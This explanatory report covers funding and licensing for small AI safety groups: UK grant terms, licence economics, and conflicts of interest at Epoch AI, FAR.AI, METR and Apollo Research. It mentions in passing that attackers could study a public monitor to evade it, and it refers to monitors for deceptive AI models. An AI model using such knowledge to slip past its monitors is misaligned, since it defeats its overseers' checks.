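The non-commercial rule applies to the funded work, so it doesn't forbid the team from selling the results later. DSIT even requires teams to keep records of any income from the funded work for seven years. After the grant ends, a team could still sell:

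- non-exclusive licences, or exclusive ones that mention DSIT's rights
- new versions that it builds with other money, since DSIT's licence covers only what it produced during the grant
- installation, updates and advice that draw on its know-how
- the use of its name, which DSIT may not put on products without consent.

New versions may be the most valuable of these. A monitor built for this year's models could be nearly useless on next year's, so customers would care more about the updates than about the original code.

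The team needs DSIT's written consent before it sells or transfers an asset that the grant paid for, and DSIT can attach conditions about the proceeds. The definition of an asset mentions equipment but is broad enough to include software, so selling the code or moving it into a spin-out might need consent, while an ordinary non-exclusive licence probably wouldn't. The agreement lasts only for the funding period, and it is unclear whether the team would still need consent afterwards.

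### ARIA's terms

ARIA also usually lets researchers own their foreground intellectual property, meaning whatever they create during the funded work. Its chief financial and operations officer, Antonia Jenkinson, explains in *Our approach to funding* (2024) that she had seen contracts take months or years, or fail, because of intellectual property clauses. Such clauses caused much the same trouble in the US fusion programme.

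The other terms depend on the recipient and the work. ARIA classes an organisation as an "enterprise" if it sells goods or services on a market. Organisations that are not enterprises get a standard grant. Enterprises get a different grant for basic research and a contract for more developed technology. A charity can be an enterprise for the part of its work that it sells, so a safety group that starts licensing its monitor may get different terms for its next award.

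| Agreement | What the funder or government gets | Main condition for the group |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT grant | A free licence that it can pass on | Funded work must be non-commercial |
| ARIA standard grant | The best price offered to any customer, and a fee on overseas deals | Limits on shares and royalties |
| ARIA basic research grant | The best price offered to any customer, and a fee on overseas sales | The group must publish within 18 months |
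| ARIA research contract | A licence to the results and discounted prices | At most a 10% profit margin on the contract |

Under the standard grant, ARIA expects researchers to look for any commercial uses of their results, whereas DSIT requires the funded work to be non-commercial. ARIA also takes no general licence to pass the work on, so a company that buys an exclusive licence can be more confident that it will remain the only user. Public bodies still have the right to buy the resulting products at the lowest price any other customer pays for the same quantity.

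But the standard grant severely limits what the group can charge to license its foreground property. The group can take up to 10 percent of the licensee's shares, measured before outside investment. Otherwise it can charge a royalty on the licensee's sales, but no upfront or annual fee. The royalty applies only to sales above a total of £50 million and can be no more than 2 percent, even for high-margin products. If a company sold £60 million of software based on the lie-detection method, the group would get at most £200,000. If the company sold £5 million a year, the group would wait ten years before earning any royalty.

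ARIA designed these limits to stop universities from taking too much of their researchers' start-ups. The clause appears under the heading "Spin-outs", but its wording covers licences to "any third party", so it may also rule out an ordinary annual fee from an AI company. A small non-profit should ask ARIA about this before relying on licence income. The limits don't apply to software the group wrote before the grant, or to services it provides independently of the project, so it could charge for support even if it couldn't charge much for the code.

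ARIA also requires the grant holder to negotiate first with any inventor who wants to commercialise the work. This makes sense in a university with thousands of staff, but in a group of three it could help one researcher leave to start a company while the other two are left with a small shareholding and a gap in the team.

ARIA allows overseas deals but charges a fee for them. If an overseas company owes the group £100,000 in royalties, the group must collect another £25,000 and pass it to ARIA. If the company refuses to pay more than £100,000 in total, the group keeps £80,000. A company counts as British only if its ultimate parent has its headquarters and main place of business in the UK. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, so it would count as overseas, as would most of the companies that build frontier models. A safety group will therefore often have to pay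 the fee when it licenses its work to the companies whose systems matter most.

Under the basic research grant, ARIA (2024) charges overseas companies 0.25 percent of their sales instead of 25 percent of the group's licence income, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean a lower fee. If sales reach £100 million and the standard royalty is 2 percent above the threshold, both fees come to £250,000. The basic research fee ends after ten years and can't exceed 20 times the grant. A company with a £500,000 grant would need £4 billion in sales to reach that limit.

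ARIA (2024) funds research contracts partly in return for a licence to the results and lower prices for public bodies. The discounts end once their total reaches a cap linked to ARIA's costs. These contracts suit a company with a product close to market, but few small safety groups will have one.

### Whether licensing pays

Universities have licensed research for decades, but most make little from it. Walter Valdivia found that most US universities don't earn enough from licences to cover the running costs of their licensing offices, according to Brookings' *Technology transfer 2.0*. In the Cobb County Courier's *US universities lose millions of dollars chasing patents, research shows*, Joshua Pearce of Western University in Canada cites research showing that just under half of these offices pay for themselves once litigation and office costs are included. That figure leaves out the time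 academics spend on patents instead of research.

A university technology transfer office needs very large sales of licensed products to cover its costs. IPWatchdog's *The Evolution of University Technology Transfer* (2020) gives the example of an office with an annual budget of $10 million. Universities typically receive a royalty of about 2 percent of sales, and the office keeps about a quarter of that. It would need $40 million in royalties to break even, so companies would have to sell $2 billion worth of licensed products.

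A few very successful licences bring in much of the licensing income that universities earn. Northwestern University earned more than $1 billion from Lyrica, a drug for seizures. According to McIntyre (2026), the University of Toronto received 57 percent of the licensing income that Canadian institutions reported for 2025. A large university can wait for one success among hundreds of inventions, but a group of three people may have only one invention to license.

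Unlike a university, a small group has no licensing office to pay for and can keep everything it earns. The three-person team from the earlier examples spends £360,000 a year. If it sold its monitor for £20,000 a year, 18 customers would cover all its costs. At a 2 percent royalty with no threshold, its licensees would need annual sales of £18 million for the royalties to cover the same costs.

Finding 18 customers would be hard if only a handful of companies build the models the monitor is for, but a smaller income could still help. Six customers would bring in £10,000 a month. If the team then lost all its grants, its £90,000 reserve would last four and a half months instead of three. But if one researcher spent half the week looking after those customers, the team would lose a sixth of its research time, which may be too much to give up to make the reserve last six weeks longer.

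University figures are only a rough guide to AI safety, where products age faster than drugs and have fewer buyers. They are also of little use for judging small non-profits. FAR.AI and Resolution have publicly described their funding, and the supporters they name are grant-makers rather than licensees. They may also have some licence income, but their announcements give no reason to expect that licences could replace a safety group's grants.

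### Charging for something everyone should use

Even if licensing earns money, it may conflict with the group's purpose. A safety method usually prevents the most harm when every developer uses it, but a group can charge for a licence only if it is willing to refuse developers who don't pay.

Suppose ten developers could use the lie-detection monitor, and each one that did would prevent £1 million of harm a year to other people. If a licence costs £50,000 a year and four developers buy one, the group earns £200,000 a year, but the other six leave £6 million of harm unprevented. Developers that already take safety seriously are more likely to pay, so a price may exclude those that need the monitor most.

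But a free monitor helps only if people use it and it keeps working. If the group gave it away and then ran out of money, perhaps only three of the ten developers would still have a working version a year later. Charging would then prevent more harm, because the fees would pay for updates. A grant for upkeep would be better still, since it would keep the monitor free and up to date. Research funders tend to prefer new work, though, and a six-month project leaves little time for maintenance.

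A group can avoid part of the conflict by releasing its code freely and charging for support. Any developer could then use the monitor, and those that wanted help installing, adapting or updating it would pay. Offering paid support may also increase adoption, because many companies hesitate to rely on software that nobody has promised to maintain. But the largest AI companies have good engineers and might never need to pay, and the group would have a reason to leave the free version hard to install.

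ARIA tried a different compromise in its 2026 cybersecurity call. Teams keep ownership of the software they build, but ARIA requires them to publish the specifications and the proofs that the software meets them. Outsiders can then check the safety claims without getting the product for free. A group with a trained monitor could similarly publish its method and test results and sell access to the running system.

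The call also lets ARIA give the commercial rights to someone else, or require the team to release its software openly, if the team has taken no steps to sell or deploy it within 12 months of the project's end. This goes further than the approach Jenkinson described in 2024, when she presented the lack of any automatic right to step in as an advantage. The rule is sensible for safety work because the public gains nothing from software that nobody uses, but it may not be very strict in practice, since a team could probably satisfy it with a few sales meetings. The projects run until November 2027, so ARIA might have to wait until late 2028 to act, and much of the software could be out of date by then.

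Sometimes a group should restrict access to its work for reasons unrelated to money. Attackers could study a public monitor to learn how to evade it, and developers could train their models on a public test set, which would make the results meaningless. A collection of prompts that cause models to misbehave could help people who want to cause that misbehaviour. A licence can restrict who receives such material and forbid recipients to share it or train models on it.

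Price is a poor way to choose who gets dangerous material, because a careless company may be able to afford a licence that a careful academic can't. The group should select users by their need for the material and their ability to keep it secure, and it could still give it to them free. If the group needs the income, it could keep a test set on its own computers and charge companies to have their models tested, without releasing the test cases.

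Grant terms can make it hard to keep dangerous material secret. DSIT's licence lets it publish whatever the team produces, and the team has no veto. DSIT would probably be careful, given its role in AI security, but the agreement also lets it pass the material to others. Under ARIA's basic research grant, a group would probably need ARIA's written consent to withhold findings for longer than 18 months because they are dangerous. A team that expects to make something risky should agree with its funder on who may see it before signing the grant. Leaving the risky part out of the funded project may not be enough under DSIT's terms, because the licence arguably covers everything the team makes during the grant.

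## How paying customers affect a research group's independence

A research group that sells its work gains income that grantmakers don't control, but it may be afraid to upset its customers. Whether the group becomes more independent depends mostly on who those customers are.

### The case for revenue

Advocates of commercial safety work argue that revenue frees a research group from grantmakers, tests whether anyone wants its work, and lasts longer than a grant round. They point out that only a few grantmakers fund AI safety, so a non-profit may have no other funder to turn to if one loses interest. A company with a sound business can approach many other investors. They also argue that a research group can spend years on the wrong problem if it keeps persuading grantmakers to fund it, whereas a company soon notices that nobody is buying. Once a safety tool is for sale, managers who have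 never thought about AI risk can buy it like any other software.

Some research groups make a milder version of this case. Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, explains in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that paid work subsidises the group's public research, draws its attention to urgent questions and brings useful feedback. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, gave fast-growing demand as a reason for becoming a company.

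The claim about freedom from grantmakers is the easiest to check, and Epoch AI's accounts give it little support. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, along with about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The Coefficient Giving grants make up about 96 percent of the donations whose size Epoch AI gives. Epoch AI doesn't state what its clients paid, so we can't tell how long it could run on that income, but it clearly still depends on one grantmaker.

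A grant can let a group do less work for paying customers. Regrantors at Manifund gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, a small publication about China and technology. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on the consulting that supported him.

A sale shows that the buyer expected the product to be worth its price, so revenue is a good test of whether a tool is useful to its buyers. A bank might pay for a monitor that stops its chatbot from misleading customers, because the bank would have to deal with the complaints. But revenue is a poor test of whether a research question matters. Nobody has an obvious reason to buy a finding that a developer should delay its next model, even if that finding would be very valuable to the public. A company that pays for a test of its own model may also prefer a lenient tester, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication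 and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in the quality of such tests.

### When one customer pays most of the bills

Licence income lasts beyond a grant round only if the customers stay. A group that costs £400,000 a year to run might get £250,000 from one licensee and the rest from grants, with £100,000 in reserve. If the licensee left and nothing replaced that income, the group would lose about £20,800 a month and use up its reserves in under five months. A new grant could take longer than that to arrive, since an applicant to the Alignment Project might have waited eight months between the application deadline and the first payment.

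The position is much safer if five licensees pay £50,000 each.

| What the group loses | Yearly shortfall | Months until the reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| Its only licensee | £250,000 | 4.8 |
| One licensee of five | £50,000 | 24 |
| Two of five | £100,000 | 12 |
| Three of five | £150,000 | 8 |
| All five | £250,000 | 4.8 |

If each licensee has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the group loses £50,000 a year on average whether it has one licensee or five. But if the five decide independently, the chance of losing all the licence income at once falls from 20 percent to 0.03 percent. The chance of losing at least one customer rises to 67 percent, so the group has to expect smaller losses more often.

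Customers in the same industry don't decide independently, though. A new generation of models could make the group's monitor useless to all five, or a slump in AI investment could force all five to cut spending. The group's reserves might shrink at the same time. Epoch AI, for example, holds semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. If the invented group held its whole reserve in such shares and they fell by 40 percent, it would last less than three months after losing its only licensee.

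Having five customers instead of one doesn't reduce the average income a group loses by publishing criticism of the industry. Suppose the group earns £250,000 a year from licences, split equally among its customers, and that publishing an embarrassing finding about a customer makes that customer 40 percentage points more likely to leave. Such a finding loses the group an average of £100,000 a year if it has one customer and £20,000 if it has five. But if the customers are all among ten companies that build frontier models, a finding about a randomly chosen one of the ten has a 10% chance of concerning a customer in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. The average loss is therefore £10,000 a year in both cases. Having more customers makes it less likely that one angry company can close the group, but it gives the group a reason to be careful about more of the industry.

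The most likely buyers of a lie-detection monitor are the developers whose models the group should be free to criticise. The monitor reads a model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't see. The bank could use the monitor only if it ran a model on its own computers or persuaded the developer to install it. The researchers looking for a lie-detection signal may therefore find it difficult to protect their independence by selling to organisations they have no reason to investigate, such as banks and hospitals.

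The group could at least ask for more notice in its contract. With six months' notice, the first group in the example would have nearly 11 months to replace its licensee instead of under five. A large customer may not want to promise that for a product that could soon be out of date, but the promise would probably cost it less than the group would gain.

### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, is a well-documented case of a customer relationship that damaged trust in research. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop it in 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published early in 2025, sets out the terms:

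- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only in time for OpenAI's December announcement of its o3 model. It then named OpenAI as a partner without explaining who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

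The mathematicians who wrote the problems had even more reason to want to know about OpenAI's funding, but many were unaware of it. Sevilla later admitted that Epoch AI had disclosed it only to contributors who explicitly asked. Had the others known, some might have declined to help an AI company improve its tests, or asked for more money. The secrecy towards the public was partly due to the customer's contract, but the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so Epoch AI was responsible for not telling them.

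Nothing in Epoch AI's statements suggests that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but Sevilla acknowledges that OpenAI's special access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". The 50 problems with hidden solutions were meant to help restore that confidence, but Epoch AI was still finishing them when it published its explanation, so it couldn't yet use them to check OpenAI's reported o3 results.

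Even a finished set of 50 gives only a rough check. If a model's true score is 25 percent on both the 50 hidden problems and the other 250, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is

√[0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)] = 6.7 percentage points

The model would have to score about 13 points higher on the problems with visible solutions before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. A smaller unfair advantage could easily go unnoticed.

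Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. By June 2025 it had also committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. The questions it asks before accepting a client now include whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. That question was not on the list Sevilla gave in 2025.

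FrontierMath was commissioned, not licensed, but most of the trouble came from terms that a licence can also contain. An exclusive licence could let one company study a test that its rivals can't see, and a confidentiality clause could stop the group from naming that company. Owning the test wouldn't help the group much if it had already given up the right to show it to others or say who had seen it.

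Epoch AI's next project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, comes closer to licensing. It is a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, each with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells access to the verifiers to help pay the mathematicians who write new problems. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI promises to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". This corrects the main fault of the original deal, since OpenAI's rivals can now buy the same access.

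OpenAI was the only buyer when the project launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and the project's Epoch AI page, which has updates up to mid-September, still lists no other. Epoch AI has grants, so losing OpenAI would probably not endanger it, but a small group that relied on such a product would be in the same position as the hypothetical group with one licensee.

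Epoch AI also decides which problems count as solved by AI, and its only customer has an interest in those decisions. In August 2026 it provisionally credited AI with solving one of the problems, which was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A researcher at Anthropic, which hadn't bought access, had reported a solution by three people and the company's model, Claude. One decision in favour of the customer's competitor is weak evidence that Epoch AI treats everyone alike, though it is better evidence than a promise.

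### Sponsors and results in medicine

Medicine has far more evidence on whether sponsors influence findings, because companies fund many trials of their own drugs and devices, and most trial reports name the funder. Researchers can therefore compare sponsored trials with others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane health research network, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

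Lundh and colleagues estimated that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. They rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

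The usual signs of a badly run trial don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. If conclusions and results matched in 90 percent of independent papers, they would match in about 75 percent of sponsored ones. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks miss an industry bias. Something other than bias could still explain part of the gap, since sponsors weren't randomly assigned to studies and companies may prefer to test products that already look promising.

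Highly cited trials follow a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies (279 of 303) and 80 percent of trials with mixed funding (85 of 106). Both groups had some company money, so this comparison does not cover fully independent trials. Trials with favourable results may also attract more citations.

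The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that, in animal tests of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, studies without company money found larger benefits on average, although sponsored studies more often drew favourable conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). The sponsored studies may have found smaller benefits because companies want accurate results from animals before paying for much more expensive trials in people.

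An AI company may likewise want an honest private test of a monitor it plans to rely on, but a flattering public report on its latest model. The medical evidence therefore applies most directly to paid evaluations that the customer or the evaluator will publish. It applies less to an ordinary licence, because the licensee hasn't paid for a particular study and may not care what the group studies next. The same pressure arises, however, if the group plans to publish something about the licensee. AI evaluators can also choose among many models, prompts and scoring rules, so a sponsor's influence could be at least as hard to detect as it is in medicine.

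### Patents and the choice of questions

A customer can also affect a group's research before there are any findings to suppress, by making some questions more profitable than others. The best evidence comes from university scientists who took out patents. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) followed 3,862 American life scientists, using data from 1968 to 1999. Of the scientists, 473 (about 12 percent) had at least one patent.

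Scientists tend to patent after a productive period of research, so simply comparing patenters with non-patenters would mislead. In the 2006 version by Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, a one-standard-deviation rise in the previous year's publications made a first patent about 20 percent more likely. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's chance of patenting each year from publications, field, employer and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to scientists whose choice was unlikely given those characteristics, so that patenters and non-patenters were similar in every recorded characteristic.

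Patenting increased the number of papers that scientists published and had a weak positive effect on their quality. This is evidence against the fear that commercial work simply crowds out public research. But the researchers found three signs of what they called a moderate change in the direction of research. After patenting, scientists wrote more papers with company co-authors, published more in journals where company authors were common, and used more title words typical of scientists who already held patents. The researchers concluded only that patenters "may be" moving towards questions of commercial interest.

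Whether that is a loss depends on the field. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart take no position, since a commercially useful question in the life sciences can also be scientifically important. Commercial usefulness and scientific importance may overlap less in AI safety. A team could easily drift from asking whether a model hides its intentions to asking how to stop a coding assistant from deleting files. Companies will pay for work on the second question, and it is worth doing, but it may not help much with the first.

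The reassuring result on output applies less well to a small group. These scientists had university salaries, and universities had offices to handle the patents and find licensees. In a group of three, every hour spent on a customer is taken from research. The study also measured output by published papers, so it would have missed any findings that scientists kept secret. Its weighting can't correct for anything missing from the data, such as a private decision to start a company.

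### Rules for taking companies' money

FAR.AI has one of the more detailed published policies on accepting such work. Its *We are committed to transparency* limits income from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10 percent of FAR.AI's annual revenue. The limit covers all developers together, which deals with the problem of having many customers in one industry. Under this rule, a group that costs £400,000 a year could take £40,000, and its £100,000 reserve could replace that income for two and a half years.

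The same limit rules out most of the benefit that advocates of revenue hope for, because the group must still raise the other 90 percent elsewhere. That is probably the right tradeoff for a group that wants to investigate AI companies. FAR.AI's supporters include the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped to finance, and the policy doesn't specify whether such a fund is acting for those companies and so counts towards the limit.

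Where practical, FAR.AI charges developers market rates so that donors don't pay for a company's work. It keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitors.

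The exception for confidential information is large. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements and give the customer ownership of work done under contract, so it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models, even though a warning is most useful before release. But it will not sign anything that limits its freedom to comment on models that are already public. If it found a fault under contract, it might be able to test the released version independently and publish what it found, but it would have to pay for the work twice and the public would hear about the fault later.

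FAR.AI also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and to say in its publications when paid work has informed the research. Readers learn more from that share than from a list of customers. Epoch AI gives dollar amounts for most of its large donors but only names, dates and short descriptions for its clients, so an outsider can't tell a $30,000 report from a $3 million contract. Neither kind of disclosure works if the customer can veto it, as OpenAI could for a time with FrontierMath.

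METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, has a stricter rule and accepts no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes of METR wrote that it was open to donations from such employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and the money stayed below half of METR's funding. Barnes listed this among the group's conflicting incentives, and METR has since removed that incentive.

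METR still depends on AI companies for access. They give it free use of their models, including a significant amount of computing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let it study their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could remove their own non-public information from it, and any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving what METR could disclose.

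A research group that refuses all payment from companies can still have a reason to avoid offending them. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which removals to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator should leave out weak claims anyway. But readers can't check how many claims it left out, or whether it would have worked harder to support them if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation.

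Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. Its conflict-of-interest rules forbid payment that depends on the outcome, and they forbid any other grant or investment from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but Apollo could still lose the next contract after a harsh report. Grant renewals create much the same problem, except that here the company paying is also the one being evaluated.

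Apollo, which had been working under a non-profit sponsor, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take with it, and paid the non-profit that amount. This protected donors, who might otherwise have funded research that private investors then got for free. Any group that moves grant-funded work into a company should do something similar.

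Apollo also raised money from investors, about $20 million by Manifund's estimate. None of the investors it named builds frontier models, so the round appears consistent with its rule against investment from companies it evaluates. Investors still expect the business to grow, and its first product is a monitor for AI coding agents. To guard against drifting from its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo is the first, and a second will join if the board grows to six. For now, the mission director can object and make a dispute visible, but the other two directors can outvote him unless he has a veto.

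Apollo Research still criticises how AI companies test their models, even after becoming a company itself. In September 2026, it argued that checking only the finished version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, and it called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The argument may well be correct, but adopting its proposal would also increase demand for what Apollo sells. Publishing research that embarrassed a large customer and brought Apollo no business would be stronger evidence of its independence.

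Apollo keeps its product team separate from its researchers and intends to expand its research with some continued philanthropic support. The separation should help protect the researchers' independence if they have their own budget and nobody in sales can delay a paper. It will help less if a fall in sales leads directly to fewer researchers, as it could in any company that pays for both teams from the same funds.

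A group of three can't be divided in this way, because the person writing a critical paper may also be the one answering the customer's emails. Instead, a host institution or a distributor could sell the licences and pay the group a fixed annual sum under a multi-year contract. The group would earn less, and the distributor would want some protection in case the product went out of date. But the researchers could publish a finding about a customer without risking that year's salaries, and they wouldn't need to know that the customer had complained.
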